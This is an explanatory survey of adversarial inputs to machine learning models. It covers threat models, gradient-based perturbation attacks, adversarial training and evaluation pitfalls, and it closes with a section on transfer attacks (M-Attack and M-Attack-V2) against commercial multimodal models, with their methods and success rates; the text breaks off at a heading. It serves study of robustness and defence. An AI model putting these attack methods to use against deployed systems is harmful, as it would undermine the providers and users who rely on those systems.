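# Crowdsourced, perturbation-based and unrestricted adversarial inputs as tests of AI systems

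## What counts as an adversarial input

An adversarial input, often called an "adversarial example", is one that an attacker has designed or chosen to make a machine learning model fail. It may be an image, a sentence, a sound recording or a computer program, and the failure may be a wrong label, a dangerous answer or an unauthorised purchase. Researchers collect such inputs as tests because a model that performs very well on ordinary data can still fail badly on data chosen to defeat it.

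Spammers were writing messages to get past filters decades ago, but the current wave of research on adversarial inputs dates from 2013. That year, Christian Szegedy and colleagues took photographs that a leading image classifier (a model that assigns each picture to a category) labelled correctly, and changed the pixels so slightly that a person would typically see no difference. The classifier gave the altered pictures different labels. Many later papers called an input adversarial only if it was made by a small change of this kind.

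Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, returned to a wider definition that Ian Goodfellow and others had given in 2017. Under this definition, an input is adversarial because an adversary supplied it, whatever its other properties. An image spammer, for example, builds the whole picture from scratch to carry an advertisement past the filter, so there is no original from which to measure a small change. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) also rejects the common belief that such inputs must be imperceptible, because that requirement would make it impossible to create one that worked on people.

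The wider definition also fits how AI systems are attacked in practice. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which describes attacking systems to find their failures before others do, reports that real attackers tend to use much simpler techniques than those in research papers. Basic methods often worked as well as attacks computed from a model's internals, which most commercial systems do not expose.

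### Three ways of finding one

If a classifier sorts photographs by the animal in them, a tester might want a picture of a cat that it labels as something else.

In a **perturbation attack**, the tester takes a cat photograph that the classifier labels correctly and has a computer search for a small change that makes the classifier mislabel it. A norm bound, written ε (epsilon), limits the change. It might, for example, allow each pixel to change by at most 8/255 of its range.

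In **crowdsourced adversarial data collection**, the tester pays people to send in cat pictures, shows them the classifier's answers, and keeps the failures that other people confirm. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) describes a version for text. Workers wrote sentences that did or did not follow from a given passage and saw a live model's prediction after each one. They earned a bonus only for sentences that fooled the model and passed a later check by other workers. Each worker wrote ten sentences per passage, which gave them time to learn how the model tended to respond and led to harder examples. The researchers then retrained the model on all the data collected so far and began another round.

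For a classifier that recognizes cats, an **unrestricted adversarial example** is any picture that people clearly judge to be a cat but the classifier does not label as one. The cat may be upside down or in a costume, or an image generator may have produced it. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) includes pixel changes, rotations and guess-and-check among the ways to find one.

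*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song et al., 2018) defines both unrestricted and perturbation-based examples formally. Let f(x) be the classifier's label for an image x, and o(x) the label that people would give it. An unrestricted adversarial example is any realistic image for which f(x) ≠ o(x). A perturbation-based example must also lie within ε of a test image that has the same true label and that the classifier gets right, so every perturbation-based example is also an unrestricted one. However, *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for evaluating unrestricted examples with human annotators, found the literature imprecise and adopted a narrower meaning, in which the attacker starts from a correctly labelled image and a person must not notice that the result has been modified.

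The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists the three methods side by side, but they can overlap, because "crowdsourced" describes who searches for the inputs, while "perturbation" and "unrestricted" describe which inputs they may submit. The CATS4ML challenge of early 2021, described in *Is a picture of a bird a bird* (2023), was both crowdsourced and unrestricted. Ten people submitted more than 14,000 pairings of an existing, unaltered photograph with a label, to expose labelling errors in a large public image collection. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports an unrestricted search without a crowd, in which a program discarded every downloaded photograph that a classifier got right and the researchers checked the rest.

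### The parts of a threat model

A threat model specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge and resources, and what the attacker may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that without a threat model, the claim that a defence works is often either impossible to refute or trivially false.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier makes any error, so an image of a cat may be classified as a dog or a toaster. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives the specific wrong answer the attacker wants. Sometimes only one kind of error matters. For example, a malware author gains when a detector passes a malicious program as harmless, but gains nothing when it flags a harmless program as malicious.

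Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. White-box access means full access to the model's parameters, and black-box access means access to its outputs only. In a transfer attack, an attacker without even black-box access computes the attack on other models and hopes that it also works on the target. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. They borrow this from cryptography, where a designer may rely on the secrecy of a replaceable key but not of the method.

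If the attacker must commit to a procedure first, the defender can collect samples of what it produces and train the model to handle them. If the defender goes first, the attacker can study the finished defence and design an attack against it, known as an adaptive attack. Gilmer and colleagues think that unclear rules about who moves first led to some wasted effort. Several papers proposed ways of detecting adversarial images without specifying whether the attacker could adapt to them, and other researchers then broke many of these detectors with adaptive attacks.

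*Budget.* Attackers have limited money, time, computing power and queries to the model. A social media site might ban a user at the first prohibited upload, in which case an attack that needs thousands of attempts is of little practical concern. (Papers also speak of a "perturbation budget", but this is the norm bound, a limit on the input and not on spending.)

### What the attacker may submit

The three methods differ most in the remaining part of a threat model, the set of permitted inputs. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five classes, ranging roughly from most restricted to unrestricted.

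| Class | What the attacker may submit | Real or plausible case |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, changed so that no person could tell | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated boxing broadcast, cropped or re-filmed to evade copyright detection |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that would look genuine to a human observer | A disguise worn past face-recognition cameras while guards watch |
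| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a required content or function | Spam, or malware that must still run |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The gap in the top row was central to Gilmer and colleagues' case. They looked for a real product whose attacker would need an undetectable change and, as of 2018, found none. Attackers may prefer subtle changes, but they can usually do without them. The favourite example in the literature was a stop sign subtly altered to confuse self-driving cars, but Gilmer and colleagues remark that knocking the sign over is easier and always works.

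Perturbation attacks are closest to the top row, but they don't fit it well. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is nearly invisible, yet for most images it is a large change under any of the usual norms. Unrestricted examples for the imaginary classifier are content-constrained, because the picture must show a cat but it can be any cat. Crowdsourced inputs can belong in different rows, depending on what the crowd is instructed to write or find.

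Tests of language models often place no limit on the input, and Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Position*. Swapping a cat photograph for a dog photograph is not an interesting attack on an image classifier, because the correct answer changes too, so researchers needed some limit on how much the picture could change. A harmful answer from a language model is unacceptable whatever the user typed, so there is no obvious comparable limit.

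Protection against one class of adversarial input may not extend to another. Gilmer and colleagues tested what was then the strongest defence for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, which had held up against small pixel changes. Its accuracy fell to zero when they altered only the background and left the digit legible. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle, with no knowledge of the model, caused an error after a median of six queries. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm bounds match real threats badly but defend them as a minimum test, since a model that fails under small perturbations will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker. Rando and colleagues also treat robustness within these bounds as necessary but not sufficient, and say the field has still largely not achieved it.

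An even simpler attacker changes nothing and submits ordinary pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Any classifier with a non-zero error rate is open to it, and many defences against perturbations raised that rate. Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, gave a different view in the same paper, arguing that for security the number of errors often matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and reuse them on other models.

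### Validity

An adversarial input is valid if its correct answer is what the attacker says it is. In a perturbation attack, the original photograph has a known label, and the tester assumes that a small enough change leaves that label correct, so no person needs to check the result. This assumption becomes less reliable as ε, the bound on the size of the change, grows. The digits with altered backgrounds were so far from their originals that a bound large enough to include them would also have included pictures of other digits.

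The other two methods need people to check what each picture shows. Brown and colleagues require a unanimous panel of judges and throw out ambiguous pictures. Song and colleagues showed each generated image to five paid workers, took the majority vote, and gave them a button for pictures that belonged to no class. As a control, they ran ordinary MNIST digits through the same procedure, and the vote matched the known label 99.6% of the time, though digits are an easy case. For the photographs in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, graduate students had to memorise several hundred categories, because many pictures contained objects from more than one.

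With language models, the difficulty is in judging the output rather than the input, because someone has to decide whether the answer was harmful. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a standard test suite for attacks on language models, compared automatic judges with human ones. An earlier method that mainly looked for refusals agreed with people about 70% of the time, while a classifier trained for HarmBench agreed with them 93% of the time. A weak automatic judge can therefore count an attack as successful when no person would.

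### Measures of success

The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of targets, on which an attack works. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still gets right when an attacker targets each one within a stated limit. Suppose the animal classifier labels 95 of 100 photographs correctly, and a perturbation attack makes it mislabel 45 of those. Robust accuracy is 50%. The attack success rate is 47% if the tester counts only the photographs that the classifier labeled correctly before the attack.

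Success rates from different studies are often not comparable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that some studies count a single try per target, while others count the best of many. An attack that succeeds on 10% of single tries has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. The researchers liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. For a fair comparison, both rates must estimate comparable quantities, and the test must measure those quantities accurately. Mazeika and colleagues found that a small setting, the length of answer that testers let a model generate, could also shift the success rate by up to 30% under older scoring methods.

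### What a failed search shows

One valid adversarial input proves that a weakness exists, but a search that finds nothing proves much less, because the defender has to show that no attack works. Carlini and colleagues call this a "negative goal". Random testing is nearly useless for this. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure. A deliberate search does far better, but if the attack is weak, the measured robust accuracy will be too high.

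Defences have repeatedly proved less robust than first reported. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 such cases, and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) puts the number of defences bypassed by adaptive attacks at over 50, all from leading venues. It also argues that outsiders are unlikely to correct the record as often for large language models, which cost much more to run and attack. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) concludes that flawed attack tools may invalidate any guarantee based on them. A defence that scores better against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one is a warning sign. The stronger attacker can do anything the weaker one can, so such a result means that its search got stuck before finding the best attack.

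For some classifiers, researchers can prove mathematically that no perturbation within ε changes the label of a particular image. The proof applies only to the images they checked, not to new ones, and only to perturbations within that bound.

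## Pixel perturbations against image classifiers

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the effect by using a computer to search for the smallest pixel change that would make a network give a photograph a chosen wrong label. In their best-known demonstration, a network labelled altered photographs of very different objects as ostriches. The altered images often fooled other networks too, including ones with a different design or different training pictures, which makes transfer attacks possible.

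Random noise reduces a classifier's accuracy far less than adversarial perturbations do. Szegedy and colleagues added noise to MNIST digits until people could hardly read them, and a network still labelled 51% correctly. Much smaller adversarial changes reduced its accuracy to zero.

Most later work uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, with 10,000 images set aside for testing. The usual limit on CIFAR-10 is a change of 8/255 to each pixel value. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

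### Attack and defence in one formula

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attacker's problem and the defender's problem as a single expression:

min_θ E_(x,y)∼D [ max_(δ∈S) L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

- x is an image, y is its correct label, and D is the distribution from which such pairs come.
- θ (theta) stands for the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
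- δ (delta) is the perturbation, one number for each pixel value, which the attacker adds to the image.
- S is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. Under the usual bound, no entry of δ may be larger than ε in either direction. Papers call this an ℓ∞ ("L-infinity") bound.
- L is the loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability.
- E means the average over all the pairs in D.

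The "max" is the attack, a search for the permitted change δ to each image that raises the loss most. The "min" is the defence, training that seeks parameters θ that keep the loss low despite this change. The attacker chooses δ after θ is fixed, so the formula describes a white-box attacker who has studied the finished network. If the whole expression is close to zero, almost no permitted change fools the network, whatever method the attacker uses to find it.

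*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) defends norm bounds but acknowledges that they leave out less restricted attackers. It also acknowledges that the bounds can overstate the attacker's control, because setting every pixel value exactly requires complete control over the model's input.

### The gradient-sign attack

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so attacks approximate it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a method that needs only one step:

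x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇ₓ L, gives for each pixel value how fast the loss would rise or fall if that value increased slightly. The attacker keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. This takes little compute, because the gradient comes from the same procedure that programmers use to train the network.

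A linear classifier shows why such small changes can have a large effect. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, which decides the label. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 inputs. Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and each input can change by at most 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing one input then shifts the score by at most about 0.0003. But if the attacker raises every input that has a positive weight and lowers every input that has a negative one, all 3,072 shifts increase the score, by a total of about 0.96. If the direction of each change is random instead, most of the shifts cancel out and the total is typically about 0.02, because the sum of random shifts grows only with the square root of the number of inputs, which here is about 55.

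More generally, the worst-case shift is ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs, so the attack is stronger on larger images. With the same weights and limit, the worst-case shift for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels would be about 47, while a random perturbation would cause a shift of about 0.12.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the same thing to happen, because designers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train. With ε at 0.25, the attack raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% for a simple linear model that told 3s from 7s. A deep network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The success of such a crude method is good evidence for the linear account, but it doesn't rule out other causes. Nine years later, Mangal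 and colleagues still considered a full explanation out of reach.

### Projected gradient descent

A single large step can overshoot, because the gradient changes as the image changes. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps instead and recalculates the direction each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image, xₜ.
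3. Move every pixel value by a small step, α, in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If any pixel value is now more than ε from its original, bring it back to the limit. This is the projection, written Π.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues set ε to 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale and used steps of size 2, with seven steps in training and 20 in their hardest test.

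PGD can still miss the worst perturbation because it only follows the loss uphill from its starting point. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues attacked individual images from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended at many different images, but their final losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that rare, isolated perturbations with a much higher loss might exist.

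### Adversarial training and what it costs

In adversarial training, the programmer attacks the current batch of images at each training step and then updates the network on the attacked versions with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with the gradient-sign attack and cut their network's error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Adding random noise of the same size to the training images barely helped.

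However, Mądry and colleagues found that with a large ε, a network trained on the one-step attack learned to handle only the narrow set of images that attack produces and had no robustness against PGD. Training on PGD worked much better. Their MNIST network kept 89.3% accuracy against the strongest attack they tried, with ε = 0.3, and their CIFAR-10 network had 45.8% accuracy under attack.

The CIFAR-10 network was 87.3% accurate on ordinary images after adversarial training, compared with 95.2% for the same design after normal training. Robustness also required larger networks. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small ones against PGD, the networks ended up giving every image the same label.

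The usual ten-step attack also makes each round of training take nine times as much computation, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Researchers have therefore kept returning to one-step training, where the old failure has reappeared under the name "catastrophic overfitting". *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026) describes a fast method that collapsed in about half its runs. After the researchers added a safeguard, none of four runs collapsed, and a small network reached 50.45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. A multi-step method still did better, but it took several times as much computation.

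### Why many defences looked strong

By 2018, researchers had proposed many alternatives to adversarial training that seemed to resist PGD. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations. The designers of each defence had argued that it would hold against white-box attackers.

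Seven of the nine defences depended on what Athalye and colleagues called obfuscated gradients. Images that would fool the network still existed within the bound, but the gradient no longer pointed towards them, so PGD failed to find them. Some defences passed the image through a processing step that had no usable gradient. Others altered the image or the network at random, so the gradient differed each time. A few ran such a long chain of calculations that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or grew out of control. Designers could have caused these problems unintentionally and reported a high robust accuracy in good faith after seeing PGD fail.

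Athalye and colleagues then built adaptive attacks that stayed within the limits each paper had set. To calculate the gradient, they replaced steps that had no usable gradient with a smooth approximation, or averaged the gradient over many random draws. Six defences failed completely and one partially, and accuracy fell to 0% for four of them. Adversarial training with PGD, one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

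The paper also describes signs that an attack may be faulty. With no limit on the change, an attacker can turn any picture into any other, so an attack that still fails on some images must be faulty. A larger ε should make the attack succeed more often, and random guessing within the bound should not find adversarial images where a gradient attack found none.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Adaptive attacks take skill and time, and the people who test a new defence are usually its inventors. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) noticed that even papers that tried to follow published guidelines could get the evaluation wrong. They wanted a test that anyone could run without tuning.

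Croce and Hein (2020) traced many of PGD's failures to two causes, one of which was its fixed step size. Their Auto-PGD starts with large steps, checks at set intervals whether the loss is still rising, and halves the step size if it has stalled.

The other was the loss. The standard loss depends on how large the network's raw scores are, although the label depends only on which score is highest. If somebody multiplies all the scores by a thousand, every label stays the same, but the network's stated confidence comes so close to 100% that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, and the network looks robust. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence with this problem. When they divided its scores by a constant, which changed none of its decisions, PGD began to work and the measured robustness dropped. They proposed a loss in which the scale cancels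 out:

−(z_y − largest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

Here z_y is the score of the correct label. The value becomes positive only when some wrong label has overtaken the correct one.

AutoAttack combines Auto-PGD under both losses with two older attacks. One of these, Square Attack, is a black-box method that makes up to 5,000 queries per image. It does not use gradients, so obfuscating gradients does not stop it. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the set on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was below the published figure in all but two cases, and in all but one with a version that uses slightly more compute. The drop was more than ten percentage points for 13 models.

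*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) made AutoAttack the standard test for a public leaderboard, which soon covered more than 120 models. Results are comparable because the leaderboard tests every model on a given track with the same attacks and the same perturbation limit. But AutoAttack is fixed in advance and does not adapt to each defence, and Croce and Hein recommended it only as a minimum test for new defences.

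A mathematical proof of robustness does not depend on the strength of any attack, but Mangal and colleagues point out that such proofs require a lot of computation. Deciding exactly whether any perturbation within ε changes a network's classification is NP-complete, so in practice exact methods do not scale to modern networks. Some faster methods sometimes fail to certify an image that is safe. Others need so much random sampling that researchers usually run them on only 1% of ImageNet's validation images.

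### Where things stand

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench with ordinary models. Papers on robustness normally report a model's clean accuracy (its accuracy on unaltered images), but seldom report what an ordinary model achieves on the same images. A reader who sees a clean accuracy of 84% therefore cannot tell whether the defence lowered it by two percentage points or ten.

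| Test and limit | Most robust model: clean accuracy | Most robust model: robust accuracy | Best ordinary model | Mean gap to best ordinary model | Mean gap to ordinary model of same or similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% | 12.0 points | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, total change (ℓ2) of 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% | 7.7 points | 3.5 points |
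| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel value | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% | 29.5 points | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel value | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% | 17.9 points | 8.5 points |

The last two columns give the gaps in clean accuracy, averaged over all the robust models in each row. The last column is the better estimate of how much adversarial training itself lowers accuracy, because the best ordinary models often have quite different designs. But about half of the matches in that column pair a robust model with an ordinary model of similar design, because no published figure was available for the same design. If only exact matches are counted, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 14.0 points, while the CIFAR-10 gaps grow slightly.

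Robustness has improved, but slowly. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from Mądry's 45.8% in 2017 to 75.28%, although the newer figure comes from AutoAttack, a harder test than the one Mądry and colleagues used. The most robust models have also given up less clean accuracy than the average robust model. On CIFAR-10, the top model's clean accuracy is 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary model. A mixture of a robust and an ordinary classifier came closest, with a gap of 4.3 points.

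The newest model in Bunzel's data dates from 2024. Rankings differ slightly between papers. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) ranks a model by Bartoldson and colleagues first on CIFAR-10, whereas Bunzel's top model is a different one from 2024 with the same network architecture. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), which describes a newer defence added to existing networks, still reports a modest loss of clean accuracy alongside better robust accuracy, and calls this a common trade-off in adversarial training.

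Researchers disagree about whether the trade-off is unavoidable. Bunzel cites a 2019 theoretical analysis that found it inherent. Mangal and colleagues argue that a classifier can in principle be accurate, robust and easy to certify if images from different classes lie far enough apart. The leaderboard can't settle the question because it only records what current training methods achieve.

### A ceiling near 90%

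Bartoldson and colleagues asked in 2024 why CIFAR-10 remained unsolved under attack when ordinary accuracy was close to 100%. One possibility was that nobody had used enough computing power. To test it, they trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on as many as 100 million computer-generated images, and varied the quality of those images as well. They then fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict the loss from the size of the network and of the training set. In its simplest form, the law is

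L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants that the researchers estimated from their results. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited resources.

Bartoldson and colleagues concluded from the laws that earlier researchers had trained networks that were too large on too few images. By correcting this, they reached 73.71% robust accuracy, a record at the time, up from 71.07%. They also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited training images of perfect quality. Reaching human performance, which they put at about the same level, would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors then available. Their own top model had needed a little over 10^21 operations.

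Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that accuracy under attack has a ceiling because some attacked images no longer show what their labels say. To check, they looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the research team labelled each image and rated their confidence as high or low, and the language model GPT-4 served as a fourth judge. An image counted as valid if two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the full test set.

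The average person did somewhat worse than the rule implies, because individuals also missed some images that others recognised. Assuming people would have classified the remaining 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the attacked test set was 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that the original label no longer fitted roughly a tenth of the attacked images. When they removed the 727 invalid images, their network's score rose from 73.71% to 79.49%.

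The predicted ceiling is strikingly close to the human figure, but both numbers are uncertain. The ceiling comes from extrapolating a scaling law far beyond the networks used to fit it. The human figure comes from three members of the research team judging tiny pictures that were altered to fool one particular network, so it does not show how well people would do against an attack aimed at them. The finding that some attacked images are invalid has stronger support, since the judges did much better on the unaltered versions.

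### When the true class changes and the answer does not

In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong label. The attack had in effect drawn a different object, and the benchmark counted recognising it as an error. A benchmark can also wrongly record a success when a perturbation changes what the picture shows but the network keeps its original answer.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, studied such inputs under the name "invariance-based adversarial examples". With f(x) again standing for the classifier's label and o(x) for the human one, x* is an example of this kind when it lies within ε of x and

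f(x*) = f(x), but o(x*) ≠ o(x)

A classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly stable under pixel perturbations, but it is useless. A less extreme example is a digit classifier that first turns every pixel pure black or pure white. This removes most small perturbations, but it also removes a faint grey stroke that turns a 1 into a 4 for any human reader.

Jacobsen and colleagues produced such images on MNIST by taking a digit, searching the training set for the most similar picture of a different digit, and moving the original towards it. They limited either how much each pixel could change (at most 0.3) or how many pixels could change. They then showed 40 people the altered images mixed with unaltered digits. The most common human answer changed for 21% of the images made under the first limit and 55% of those made under the second, where the typical attack altered about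 25 of the 784 pixels.

Almost every classifier kept its old answer on all the images that people labelled differently after changes within the per-pixel limit. The undefended model did so too, so this result does not show that robustness was to blame. Results under the other limit gave some evidence that it was. A classifier built to withstand changes to a few pixels agreed with people on 38% of the relabelled images, compared with 54% for the undefended model, though one of the other robust models agreed on 58%.

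Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, found that the more robust a model was to ordinary perturbations, the more often it disagreed with people on images altered to change the right answer. They also attacked a model whose designers had proved that, for 87% of the MNIST test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its correct answer. The model agreed with human labels on 60% of the images they generated automatically within that limit and 12% of those they altered by hand. The proof was sound, but it guaranteed that the model's answer would stay the same even when the right answer had changed.

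Choosing a better ε does not remove the difficulty. For any image, there is a smallest change that would make people label it differently. If ε is smaller than that change, larger changes that people would ignore, such as a shift in the background, may still fool the classifier. If ε is larger, a classifier that keeps the same label for every change within ε must mislabel some of the changed images. A different distance measure could in theory avoid both errors by always placing images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues proved that building such a measure is as hard as the classification task itself, because anyone who had it could label a new image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

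The limits in these MNIST experiments were about ten times the usual 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because it was the only image task on which networks could withstand large perturbations, and they expected the same conflict to appear on photographs once networks became robust enough. The invalid CIFAR-10 images that Bartoldson and colleagues found four years later suggest that 8/255 is already enough to change what people see in some photographs.

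## Altered images against commercial AI models

The companies behind GPT-6 Astra, Claude and Gemini keep their models' parameters secret, so outsiders can't compute the gradients that projected gradient descent needs. They can only send a picture with a question and read the reply.

An attacker could work from the model's replies alone, changing the image a little at a time and keeping the changes that help. This has worked badly on models that answer in free text. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) tested an older attack of this kind with about 800 queries per image. The attack succeeded on 3% of images against GPT-5, 2% against Gemini 3.5 Flash and none against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Transfer attacks, which the attacker computes on open models, have done much better.

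### How the attack transfers

A model that accepts pictures usually passes them first through an image encoder, a network that turns each picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. Pictures with similar content get similar embeddings. Several good encoders are public, including versions of CLIP, which was trained on pictures paired with captions.

The attacker chooses a source image x, such as a panda, and a target image t, such as a dog. The attack then searches for a small change δ that moves the panda's embedding towards the dog's:

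max_(|δ| ≤ ε) average over i of cos( gᵢ(x + δ), gᵢ(t) )

Each gᵢ is an open encoder, and ε limits the change to each pixel value. Cosine similarity (cos) is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The attacker has the parameters of every gᵢ, so the search can follow gradients much as projected gradient descent does. The attacker then sends the altered panda to the closed model, hoping that its hidden encoder represents pictures similarly. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy show an altered panda that GPT-5, Gemini and Claude all described as a dog.

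Early attacks of this type often failed on commercial models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, found that about 20% of the answers in failed attacks were vague, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". The models seemed to detect something unusual but no particular object. Li and colleagues' method, M-Attack, matches random crops of the altered image to the target, which puts recognisable detail into many parts of the picture. Matching whole images instead brought the embeddings closest together on the open models but succeeded least often on the commercial ones, probably because the search overfitted to the open models.

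In March 2025, M-Attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. OpenAI has since released two more generations of models.

### M-Attack-V2

The original M-Attack succeeds only 40% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026, revised October 2026) traces part of the problem to the attack's random crops. Many encoders divide a picture into a fixed grid of patches, so moving a crop by a few pixels changes what every patch contains. The gradients from two successive crops were almost unrelated, even when the crops overlapped heavily.

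M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients from ten crops at each step. Zhao and colleagues treat each gradient as a useful direction that all crops share plus an error specific to one crop. If the errors have variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance after averaging K crops is at most

σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) ρσ²

Averaging over ten crops removes 90% of the variance if their errors are uncorrelated, and 81% if the correlation is 0.1. The new version also adds a few pictures similar to the target as extra targets and uses a different set of open encoders.

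The main test used 100 pairs of source and target images and allowed each pixel value to change by up to 16 on the 0–255 scale, twice the usual limit for CIFAR-10. The commercial model described the altered image, and a judge model, GPT-6.1 Sol, compared that description with a description of the target image. A similarity score of at least 0.3 out of 1 counted as a success. The judge also checked the descriptions for keywords that people had assigned to each target.

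| Model under attack | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | M-Attack-V2 on 1,000 pairs | M-Attack-V2: all keywords present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 53% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 52% | 16% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% | 61% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | Not tested | 48% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% | 88% | 35% |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% | 97% | 47% |

The last column comes from the 100-pair test, so chance alone could move a result of 60% by about ten percentage points in either direction. Results also varied between runs. In another of the paper's experiments with the same perturbation limit, M-Attack-V2 scored 68% on Astra and only 58% on Luna. The improvement over M-Attack is better supported than the exact rates because it also appeared on 1,000 pairs, where success on Astra rose from 28% to 53%.

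This kind of attack can succeed more than 60% of the time. When Zhao and colleagues added two open models of other types to the search, success rose to 73% on Astra and 75% on Sol.

On a single consumer graphics card, an RTX 4090, M-Attack-V2 took about 24 seconds per image, compared with 22 for M-Attack. That timing used two crops per step, while the main results used ten and so needed more computation.

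M-Attack-V2 succeeded much more often at a higher perturbation limit. At a limit of 8, it succeeded on 44% of images against Astra and 51% against Sol, compared with 13% and 20% at a limit of 4. People can also sometimes see the larger changes. Zhao and colleagues showed people a mix of altered and untouched images and asked which were which. At a limit of 16, people identified 42% of the altered images and wrongly flagged only 2% of the untouched ones. At a limit of 8, they identified 27% of the altered images.

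### VISTA

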